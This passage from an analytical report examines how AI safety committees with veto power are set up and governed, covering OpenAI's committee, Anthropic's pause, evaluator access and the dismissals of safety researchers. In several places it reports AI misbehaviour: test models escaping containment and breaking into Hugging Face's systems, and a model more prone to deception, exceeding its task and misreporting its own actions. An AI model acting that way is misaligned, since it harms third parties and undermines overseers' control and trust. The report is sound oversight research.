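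The public does not know which models the committee's two formal requests delayed, when, for how long or why. Both requests may predate the October 2025 commitments, because the committee was already at work in 2024. Not For Private Gain counts them as compliance with OpenAI's commitment that the committee may halt releases, which is generous if they came before that commitment. Management agreed to both requests, so nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the committee insists and the chief executive refuses. Executives may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they were ready to accept.

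### The committee's independence and reach

When the commitments were new, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. He added that the commitments might turn out to be just "words on paper". Calvin is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had served him with a subpoena at home while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and he and four others signed Not For Private Gain's report in September 2026.

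By then the coalition had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive, and the committee itself consists of part-time directors. Staff could be working for the committee without a public announcement, and OpenAI's agreement to supply the nonprofit with people and resources is confidential. At the Musk trial, however, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to the coalition's suspicion. Asked about safety research staff, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

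The two boards also have nearly the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other committee member helps direct the company whose release the committee may have to block. Their duty to consider only the mission applies in both roles, but nobody can easily check why a director decided as they did. The commitments required a second director who served only the nonprofit by late October 2026. About a month before that deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

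Overlap can help because the company's directors know its plans, while a committee of outsiders might learn of a release only when it was ready. But the nonprofit could find it awkward to dismiss company directors who were also its own board members. Whether inside knowledge outweighs this conflict depends partly on how the committee votes and what its members can see.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident raised the question of how early the committee becomes involved, because the models were not yet on sale and a power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented it. The coalition could not establish whether the committee had been told about earlier containment failures or had any part in the decisions to continue testing. OpenAI has said that the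 committee will oversee the investigation.

The coalition treats the incident as a sign that the company may be failing to put safety first, and rates its compliance with the mission-only duty "potentially noncompliant". The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because directors who consider only the mission can still make mistakes, and so can the staff below them. The incident does support a narrower criticism of the committee, which either did not know enough about the testing to intervene, knew and did not stop it in time, or had no power over tests. OpenAI could settle the matter by disclosing when the committee first heard of the problem.

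In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, although the company had said it would review the document at least once a year. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power to require mitigations. It also set out no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated its model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities while those safeguards were still missing. It announced in August that it would update the framework and take steps to slow its training in the meantime. Such gaps make the committee's freedom to go beyond the written thresholds matter more, but the committee has to judge a model like Astra without a standard agreed in advance.

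The commitments require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, with the first due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when and how the committee had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Without such disclosures, the attorneys general can judge the committee much better than the public can, because OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly.

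### Releases that companies held back themselves

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly slowed their own work. OpenAI acted first, saying on 28 September that it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The launch had been due in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release because the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task in order to complete it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company "a fair bit of credit" for the decision, which came a day before its developer conference and led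 some users to promise to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI said it would keep the underlying base model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it.

Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter's committee may have ordered the halt, supported a decision that executives had already reached, or heard about it afterwards. If it ordered the halt, this would be the first publicly known case in which it stopped a named model. If Jain's staff persuaded the executives, the case shows instead that internal advice can work when the test results are bad enough and the company is already under pressure. OpenAI was under outside pressure at the time. It had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two months earlier, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision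 within a wider push in the industry to slow down.

Anthropic made its announcement on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Its chief executive calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports differ on the main step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training.

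*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph from Amodei's essay about a delay in training. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A committee that could only veto releases could not have ordered this delay, because there was no model yet to release.

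Amodei attributes the decision to "we", and the paragraph does not show whether he made the decision himself, the board voted on it, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had any say. The trust may have influenced the decision through the directors it elects, but the announcement does not provide evidence that it did.

Outsiders also had trouble judging how much Anthropic was giving up. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside would surely expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could check a claim like this if the company let them publish their findings.

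Other steps more clearly require the company to give something up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

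The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise could have many causes, and two months earlier Jackson had seen signs that investors disliked talk of safety problems. But if shareholders sometimes welcome caution, safety and profit conflict less often than supporters of a veto assume.

These decisions support the argument for advisory review, because both companies gave something up without any public sign that a binding refusal had forced them to. They do not show what either company would do if its executives wanted to release a model and its safety staff objected, which is the situation a veto is meant for. A veto would also change who decides when a pause ends. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company that wants to train the model will also decide when it has met the conditions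 for doing so. At OpenAI, if the committee requires a mitigation before a release, Kolter and his colleagues can insist on seeing it in place first.

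## Who sits on the committee, how it votes and what it can see

Even a committee with a sound legal veto will seldom use it if the chief executive picks the members, decides each year whether to keep them and chooses which test results they see. Rules on membership, voting and access are supposed to prevent this.

### Choosing, paying and removing members

A bad first round of appointments can destroy a board, as Google's council showed. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a temporary formation committee with the time and knowledge for the task choose the first members. Meta used one for its Oversight Board, while Axon's directors appointed the first members of its ethics board themselves. A board can then fill its own vacancies, which stops the company from gradually changing the board's direction through new appointments. But members who choose their successors may keep choosing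 people who think as they do. Meta's board widens the field by accepting nominations from the public, though a committee of the board still makes the selection.

Fixed terms protect a member from losing the seat after one unwelcome vote. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for a total of nine years. Sahoo and colleagues prefer terms of two or three years, with a limit of two terms, staggered so that nobody can replace the whole committee at once. Renewal weakens this protection if the company decides on it, because a member who wants another term has a reason to please the company. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

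Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed during their term only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case. Someone still has to judge whether the stated reason is the real one, and it is safer to leave that to fellow members or outside trustees than to the managers whose release the member has just opposed.

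Pay affects who can serve on a committee and how independent they are. Axon gave each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every board meeting attended, or $15,000 for a year with the usual two official meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Without pay, seats go to people with a private income or a tolerant employer, and few of them could spend weeks studying a model. Generous pay gives members more to lose by annoying the company, though a trust like the one that funds Meta's board reduces this pressure. Paying members in company shares is worse than paying them a salary, because blocking a release may lower the shares' value. Schuett and colleagues would make members with a conflict of interest abstain, and point out that one conflict matters more on a small board.

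Most boards will probably need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Members without technical knowledge may not notice that a company's safety test was too easy, and members without legal knowledge may not realise the extent of their powers. Boards vary in size; Google's, for example, had eight members and Meta's 22. A larger board can take more cases but has more trouble agreeing.

How much time members give a board matters at least as much as how many members there are. None of the outside boards examined seemed to require full-time work. A board that meets twice a year, as Axon's did, can discuss principles, but it cannot examine every release from a company that updates its models every few months. A board also needs the right to call its own meetings, because if only the company can convene it, members may first learn of an emergency from the newspapers.

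### Seats for the people at risk

Sahoo and colleagues argue that communities affected by a system know things about its use that experts don't, and that consulting these communities without giving them votes wastes this knowledge. They propose a committee of eight to ten members with equal votes. Two or three are technical researchers elected by their colleagues, one or two are specialists in ethics or policy, and one is a lawyer. Affected communities appoint two or three more, and professional bodies may add one or two outside experts.

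Community members would receive $50–100 an hour, or $5,000–10,000 a year, along with training, travel costs, interpreters and their own lawyer. This support is meant to prevent token membership, in which the presence of a representative who cannot follow the technical discussion makes the decision look more inclusive than it was.

Suppose the committee is reviewing a face-matching system for police. A resident of a heavily policed neighbourhood may know that officers there stop people on weak matches, regardless of the manual. An engineer would struggle to learn that from test data. The usual objection to giving residents a seat is that they may be unable to tell whether the vendor's error rate is credible. This has some force, but the lawyer on the committee has the same problem, and both can ask the engineer.

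The objection about mandate is harder to answer. Sahoo and colleagues raise it themselves, asking "Who appointed these veto committees?", and respond with transparent appointments, public meetings, fixed terms and a right of appeal. These measures don't determine which organisation should represent a neighbourhood where some residents want more cameras and others want none. For a general-purpose model, the affected community is nearly everyone. Community seats therefore make most sense for a system with a definite use and an identifiable group of people at risk.

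Their design also gives communities less power than they argue for. They want affected populations to "directly hold veto authority", but in their sample charter for a university, only two of the eight members represent the community. A refusal takes five votes, so those two need three other members to vote with them. The charter does let outside community representatives start a review, which may matter more than the two votes if nobody would otherwise review the project.

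### How many objections should stop a release

The number of votes needed for a refusal changes what a committee catches. Take seven members, each of whom recognises a dangerous system with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.2. If they judge independently, the chance that exactly k of them object to a dangerous system is

C(7, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from seven. Adding up the cases in which enough members object gives the share of dangerous systems that the committee stops. Replacing 0.7 with 0.2 and 0.3 with 0.8 gives the share of safe ones.

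| Objections needed | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% |
| 4 (majority) | 87% | 3% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.5% |

If any single member can block a system, hardly any dangerous ones get through, but the committee also stops about four out of five safe ones, and managers would soon look for ways around it. If blocking requires a two-thirds majority, or five votes out of seven, almost every safe system gets through, but the committee catches fewer dangerous ones than a single member deciding alone, who would catch 70 per cent.

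The best threshold depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much worse a false approval is than a false block. If ten systems in a hundred are dangerous, lowering the threshold from four objections to three blocks about one more dangerous system and about ten more safe ones. That seems worthwhile for models that might help somebody make a bioweapon, but not for software that schedules hospital cleaning.

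These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same managers brief them all. Suppose that in half of all cases every member adopts the briefing's conclusion, which is right as often as one member would be, and that in the other half they judge for themselves. Each member is still right as often as before, but a majority of seven now stops only 79 per cent of dangerous systems (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.87), and it stops 12 per cent of safe ones. A committee of 21 would stop 84 per cent of dangerous systems, and adding more members could never raise that above 85 per cent. If members always followed the briefing, a committee of 21 would do no better than one person. Such a committee would gain more from a second source of information than from more members.

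Real members also talk to each other before they vote. A member who has spotted a flaw can convince the rest, which makes the committee better than the formula predicts, or a confident chair can talk that member out of the objection. Asking members to write down their views before the discussion would preserve some of their independence.

Schuett and colleagues note that a board can count its majority from all members or only from those present, and that too high a threshold biases it towards inaction. If three of the seven members are absent and a refusal still takes four votes, all four present must object, and the chance of stopping a dangerous system falls to 24 per cent. If a refusal takes only a majority of those present, which is three of the four, the chance is 65 per cent. Sahoo and colleagues' procedure for military research grants makes inaction riskier still, because a committee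 that has not decided within 30 days is treated as having given permission. If the committee needed four votes to approve a release, instead of four to refuse it, absences would cause delays.

### Staff, budget and access

Part-time members can't read thousands of test transcripts, so the committee needs staff. It needs to hire them itself, because employees on loan from the company will eventually go back to the managers whose project they criticised. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research for Axon's ethics board and drafted its reports. Meta's Oversight Board has a budget of about $20 million a year.

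A budget also lets the committee commission its own tests. Schuett and colleagues doubt that this adds much if the company already pays for an outside audit, but a committee that commissions the audit can choose the questions, including those the company would rather not ask.

Recent agreements with outside evaluators give some idea of how much a company is willing to show. These evaluators have no vote, but a committee would need similar access or have to rely on theirs. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a first trial: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

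Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, may ask for redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment and calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

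The agreement also has useful protections. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can judge how much the limits affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. The committee should therefore learn things the public does not, though its members will need time and help to use them.

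Access to people is narrower. Six Apollo Research evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

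Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a careless evaluator could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily running the trial with credible partners, but finds that the trial falls short of Altman's promise. Anthropic has been more open but also keeps some control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

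### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator became a public dispute on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI had brought in METR, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

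OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not publish the details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

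Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In it they add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood.

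Balesni's case also involved outsiders. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

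Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the three have an interest in presenting their own conduct favourably. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be partly true if he gave METR something that he thought the investigation required but OpenAI thought it had never authorised. A written rule on what staff may give evaluators would have helped both sides, and the letter includes a request that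 OpenAI adopt one.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. The company told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), and METR was among the four organisations it chose in November. The limits on access in that trial are closer to what the researchers feared, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals caused those limits.

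### A channel for people who report problems

Whoever was right, an engineer who saw three colleagues leave may decide not to tell METR or a committee member about a worrying test. Schuett and colleagues propose that an ethics board serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer finds a severe flaw and the head of research threatens dismissal, the engineer can go to the board, which can take the matter to the company's directors or suggest where to get legal help. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, the engineer can describe sensitive details without making them public.

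This works only if staff know about the channel and trust it, and if at least one member has experience with such cases. A board that accidentally reveals an employee's name could do more harm than having no channel. Requiring evaluators to involve the company when an employee contacts them without approval creates a similar danger, because the employee's concern may be about the managers who will then hear of it. A committee could avoid this by naming one outside member to receive reports and keeping the sender's identity from management. It should still check what it hears, because whistleblowers may describe things too negatively and managers too positively.

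Sahoo and colleagues would use law and institutional rules to ban retaliation against committee members who refuse a project and staff who report that someone has ignored a refusal. They would also protect members from lawsuits over decisions made in good faith. California's SB 53 already bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the problem. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

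### Insiders and outsiders

Schuett and colleagues find that a board of employees gets information more easily and better understands how the company works. Its members know whom to ask, and may hear over lunch that a test went badly. But members who oppose a profitable release risk their careers. An outside board can object more freely but takes longer to learn about problems.

Mixed arrangements make up for some of what each side lacks. Outside members can sit in on research meetings, and Microsoft's internal ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups. But long contact may lead outsiders to sympathize with the people they review or hope for a job with them. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotating members addresses the same problem, but newcomers need months to rebuild the knowledge lost with each departure.

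Outsiders' lack of inside knowledge is probably easier to correct than employees' dependence on the company. Documents, staff and interviews can make up for much of what outsiders don't know, but an employee still depends on whoever can promote or dismiss them. That favours giving the votes to outsiders and requiring insiders to answer their questions, as long as the company does not choose which insiders they may ask.

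## What is reviewed, when, and what the committee can decide

Even a committee with well-chosen members and good access can fail if a project reaches it too late, or never reaches it because somebody has called the project a test. In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims for housing support a year and wants to buy software that compares each claim with tax and bank records and scores it for likely fraud. Claims above a cut-off go to an investigator, who can stop the payment. The agency loses money if the tool misses a fraud, but a family may lose its home if an investigator acts on a false flag. The agency has an ethics committee whose refusal is binding unless the responsible minister uses a stated override.

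### What triggers a review

The agency first needs a written rule about which projects go to the committee. The rule could be based on what a system can do. Microsoft and OpenAI used this approach for their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures they established in 2021. According to Microsoft, a model that reached a capability threshold defined by the two companies needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". This approach suits general-purpose models, whose uses are open-ended, but it would miss the fraud tool, which could be a simple statistical formula and still do serious harm.

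A trigger based on use, such as "any software that influences whether a person receives a benefit", would cover the agency's tool, though the project's manager could try to avoid review by describing it as a way of sorting paperwork. A trigger based on the number of people affected is easier to check, but the agency could stay under the limit by buying the tool separately for ten districts. A numerical limit also exempts systems that do grave harm to a few people. Use is therefore the better main trigger for critical applications, with a capability trigger for general-purpose models. The number of people affected can determine how thorough the review should be.

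Nobody who wants a project to go ahead should decide doubtful cases. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*), but that does not establish what Altman told Murati. If only the committee's own staff could grant an exemption, and only in writing, an executive in her position could ask to see the document.

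### Review before training and internal use

Only the agency's staff will use the fraud tool, so a committee that reviews only public releases would never see it, even though the tool could affect 200,000 households. The committee should first review the project before the vendor trains the model, when it can still ask whether the agency may use people's bank records for this purpose. It should then review the finished tool before investigators receive any scores.

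The Hugging Face break-in gives AI companies another reason to review internal use. After running tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the models under test lacked protections that customers' versions had. Employees had worried in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

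A committee cannot review every experiment when a company runs thousands, so it needs a threshold for these too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one way to set it. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger training runs until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI imposed these limits on itself after an accident, but a committee could set similar ones beforehand. It would have to watch for managers dividing a large run into small ones.

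### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were talking to. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of OpenAI for *The New Yorker*, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings.

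OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, also says that Altman did not tell the board. Madhyamam Online adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, which somebody at the company must have known about.

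Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the matter publicly in 2024, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recorded the company's denial. The summaries of the *New Yorker* investigation and Hagey's reporting don't give Microsoft's reason for going ahead without approval.

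The test ran only in India and before the official launch, but the people in it were ordinary users. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 one of them complained on a Microsoft support forum that a company chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". It is not certain that GPT-4 produced that reply, but a review board would have wanted to read the complaint, which came months before the new Bing alarmed American journalists with similar behaviour. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or anything it had learned from it.

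The board's rule, as Microsoft describes it, covered "downstream deployment", which includes putting a model into a search engine. The problem was probably enforcement more than wording. One partner controlled the search engine, and nothing stopped it from going ahead when the other objected. The benefits agency could face the same problem if a manager started a "pilot" in one district without telling the committee. A pilot can still stop a family's rent money, so the rule should treat a test as deployment whenever the output can affect a real person, and exempt only silent tests, in which nobody acts on the scores. The agency's IT department could also enforce the rule by refusing to connect any tool to the payment system without a decision number from the committee.

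### The burden of proof

The evidence the agency submits with the fraud tool will have gaps. Suppose the vendor tested the tool on 5,000 old claims, of which only 60 came from people with a court-appointed guardian. Sixty claims are too few to tell whether the tool treats such people fairly. If the committee has to prove danger before it can refuse, the agency may go ahead. If the agency has to show that the tool is safe enough, it must find more records or not use the tool on these claimants.

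The second rule is better for critical applications because the agency and its vendor have the data and can pay for more tests. But it may delay a useful tool for months because evidence is expensive to collect, and small vendors will find this harder than large ones. The committee should therefore ask for less evidence where a mistake is easy to reverse.

Under this rule, a good result does not excuse a skipped review. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told them a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert and was assuming the allegations were true, but his reasoning is sound, because a company that skips a review and gets lucky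 has learned nothing about whether its next model is safe.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power, rail and offshore oil have long used safety cases. The applicant states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. The applicant also lists the assumptions, so that a reader can see which ones would invalidate the argument if false.

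For the fraud tool, the main claim might be that no more than 500 honest households a year will wrongly lose a payment. Three smaller claims could support it:

- About 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, as past investigations suggest.
- The tool flags 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones, according to tests on records the vendor has not seen.
- Investigators clear at least 95 per cent of the honest claims that the tool flags, according to a trial in which they did not know the right answers.

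Of the 200,000 claims, 4,000 are fraudulent, and the tool flags 3,200 of them. It also flags 9,800 of the 196,000 honest claims, so three-quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If investigators clear 95 per cent of these innocent people, 490 households wrongly lose money, which is just within the limit. If investigators trust the score too much and clear only 70 per cent, 2,940 households do. The tool's safety therefore depends mostly on the investigators, and the committee could not have learned this from the vendor's accuracy figures alone.

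OpenAI's announcement about Astra contains parts of such a case. It sets out two routes to severe harm, criminals misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation, and gives test results for each. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, the earlier model pursued them in 56 per cent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent of the trick requests, the argument also depends on other layers of protection, such as filters and account restrictions. The announcement gives no comparable figures for those. A committee would have asked for them, but OpenAI assessed its own argument.

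Safety cases can fail because their writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A committee can guard against this by paying someone to look for flaws in the safety case. It must also hold the agency to the stated use, because a safety case for a system that chooses which claims to check first does not justify using that system to stop payments automatically.

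### Questions, tests and the deadline

Before the review starts, the committee should define a complete submission and fix the version it will examine. The deadline then runs from the day the submission is complete and pauses while the committee waits for an answer to a question. Otherwise the vendor can submit half the file, answer slowly and complain about delay. The committee should also agree the pass marks for independent tests before anyone sees the results, and choose the test records itself. Even then, good results on past claims are only limited evidence of how the system will perform on future ones.

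A fixed launch date can weaken a committee's review. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to its GPT-4o launch party before safety testing had begun. The company admitted that the launch was stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. According to a later *Financial Times* report, relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers got days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Faster testing is not necessarily worse if more of it is automated, but people who have already announced a launch date are less willing to hear about problems.

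OpenAI did have a sensible precaution for GPT-4o. The Sun Journal quotes a company representative on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. The benefits agency could likewise plan to continue its present checks if the committee refuses approval.

The committee may also miss its own deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, as in Sahoo and colleagues' procedure, managers gain by submitting everything in the same busy month. If it counts as refusal, the committee can block a project without ever explaining why. For the fraud tool, a missed deadline should mean that the agency may not start, and the file should go automatically to a named outside reviewer, who must decide within a set time. Approval by default is acceptable for minor changes that the agency can undo quickly.

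### Six possible decisions

A committee that can only approve or refuse will be reluctant to refuse a tool with one correctable fault. Giving the committee more options helps, provided that it states the limits of each.

| Decision | Effect on the fraud tool | What the committee must state |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agency may use the tested version | The permitted use and the date approval ends |
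| Approve with conditions | The agency may use it if, for example, investigators phone each claimant before stopping a payment | Who checks each condition, and what happens if the agency breaks it |
| Limit to a trial | One district may use it for six months | The maximum number of claims, and the results that would end the trial early |
| Defer | The agency must wait | The missing evidence and the date of the next decision |
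| Refuse | The agency may not use it | The reasons, and what would justify a new application |
| Withdraw | The agency must stop using a tool already in operation | How fast, what replaces it, and who rechecks the people it flagged |

Trials and deferrals are the easiest decisions to abuse. A trial without an end date becomes normal use, and a committee that keeps deferring in effect refuses the application without giving reasons. A conditional approval also does little if the agency may start using the system before meeting the conditions.

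AI companies already use limited releases. Schuett and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer publishes a smaller model first and larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse. OpenAI did this with GPT-2. It at first limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers. For the preview of GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). Such limits reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they protect outsiders less well if the model itself may act without authorisation, since one customer's copy could be enough to harm them.

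### Monitoring, renewed review and emergency stops

Once the agency uses the tool, the committee needs figures from a source other than the people who want to keep it. Counting successful appeals would understate the tool's errors, because many wrongly accused claimants will give up without appealing. An independent team should recheck a random sample of flagged claims each month. If a later version can gather documents and write up its own findings, the committee also needs logs that the software cannot alter. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra showed that the model could fail to report accurately what it had done.

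The committee should review the tool again if it gets a new use, a new source of data or a lower cut-off. The vendor could avoid this by making many small updates, each too minor to trigger a review, so the committee should compare every version with the one it approved, not with the previous one. Approval should also have an expiry date, so that the committee eventually reviews any changes these rules miss.

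If a problem cannot wait for a meeting, such as the tool suddenly flagging every claimant whose name contains an accent, the chair or a deputy should be able to suspend the tool that day. The suspension would lapse unless the full committee confirmed it within a week. Payments should continue in the meantime, because freezing them would hurt the claimants the suspension is meant to protect. Automatic stops are faster but interrupt legitimate work, as OpenAI warned users the monitors on Astra would.

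The agency may also cite an emergency, such as a wave of false claims after a flood, to start early. Short-term permission from a named official is reasonable if it expires automatically and nobody can renew it without a full review.

### Reasons, appeals and overrides

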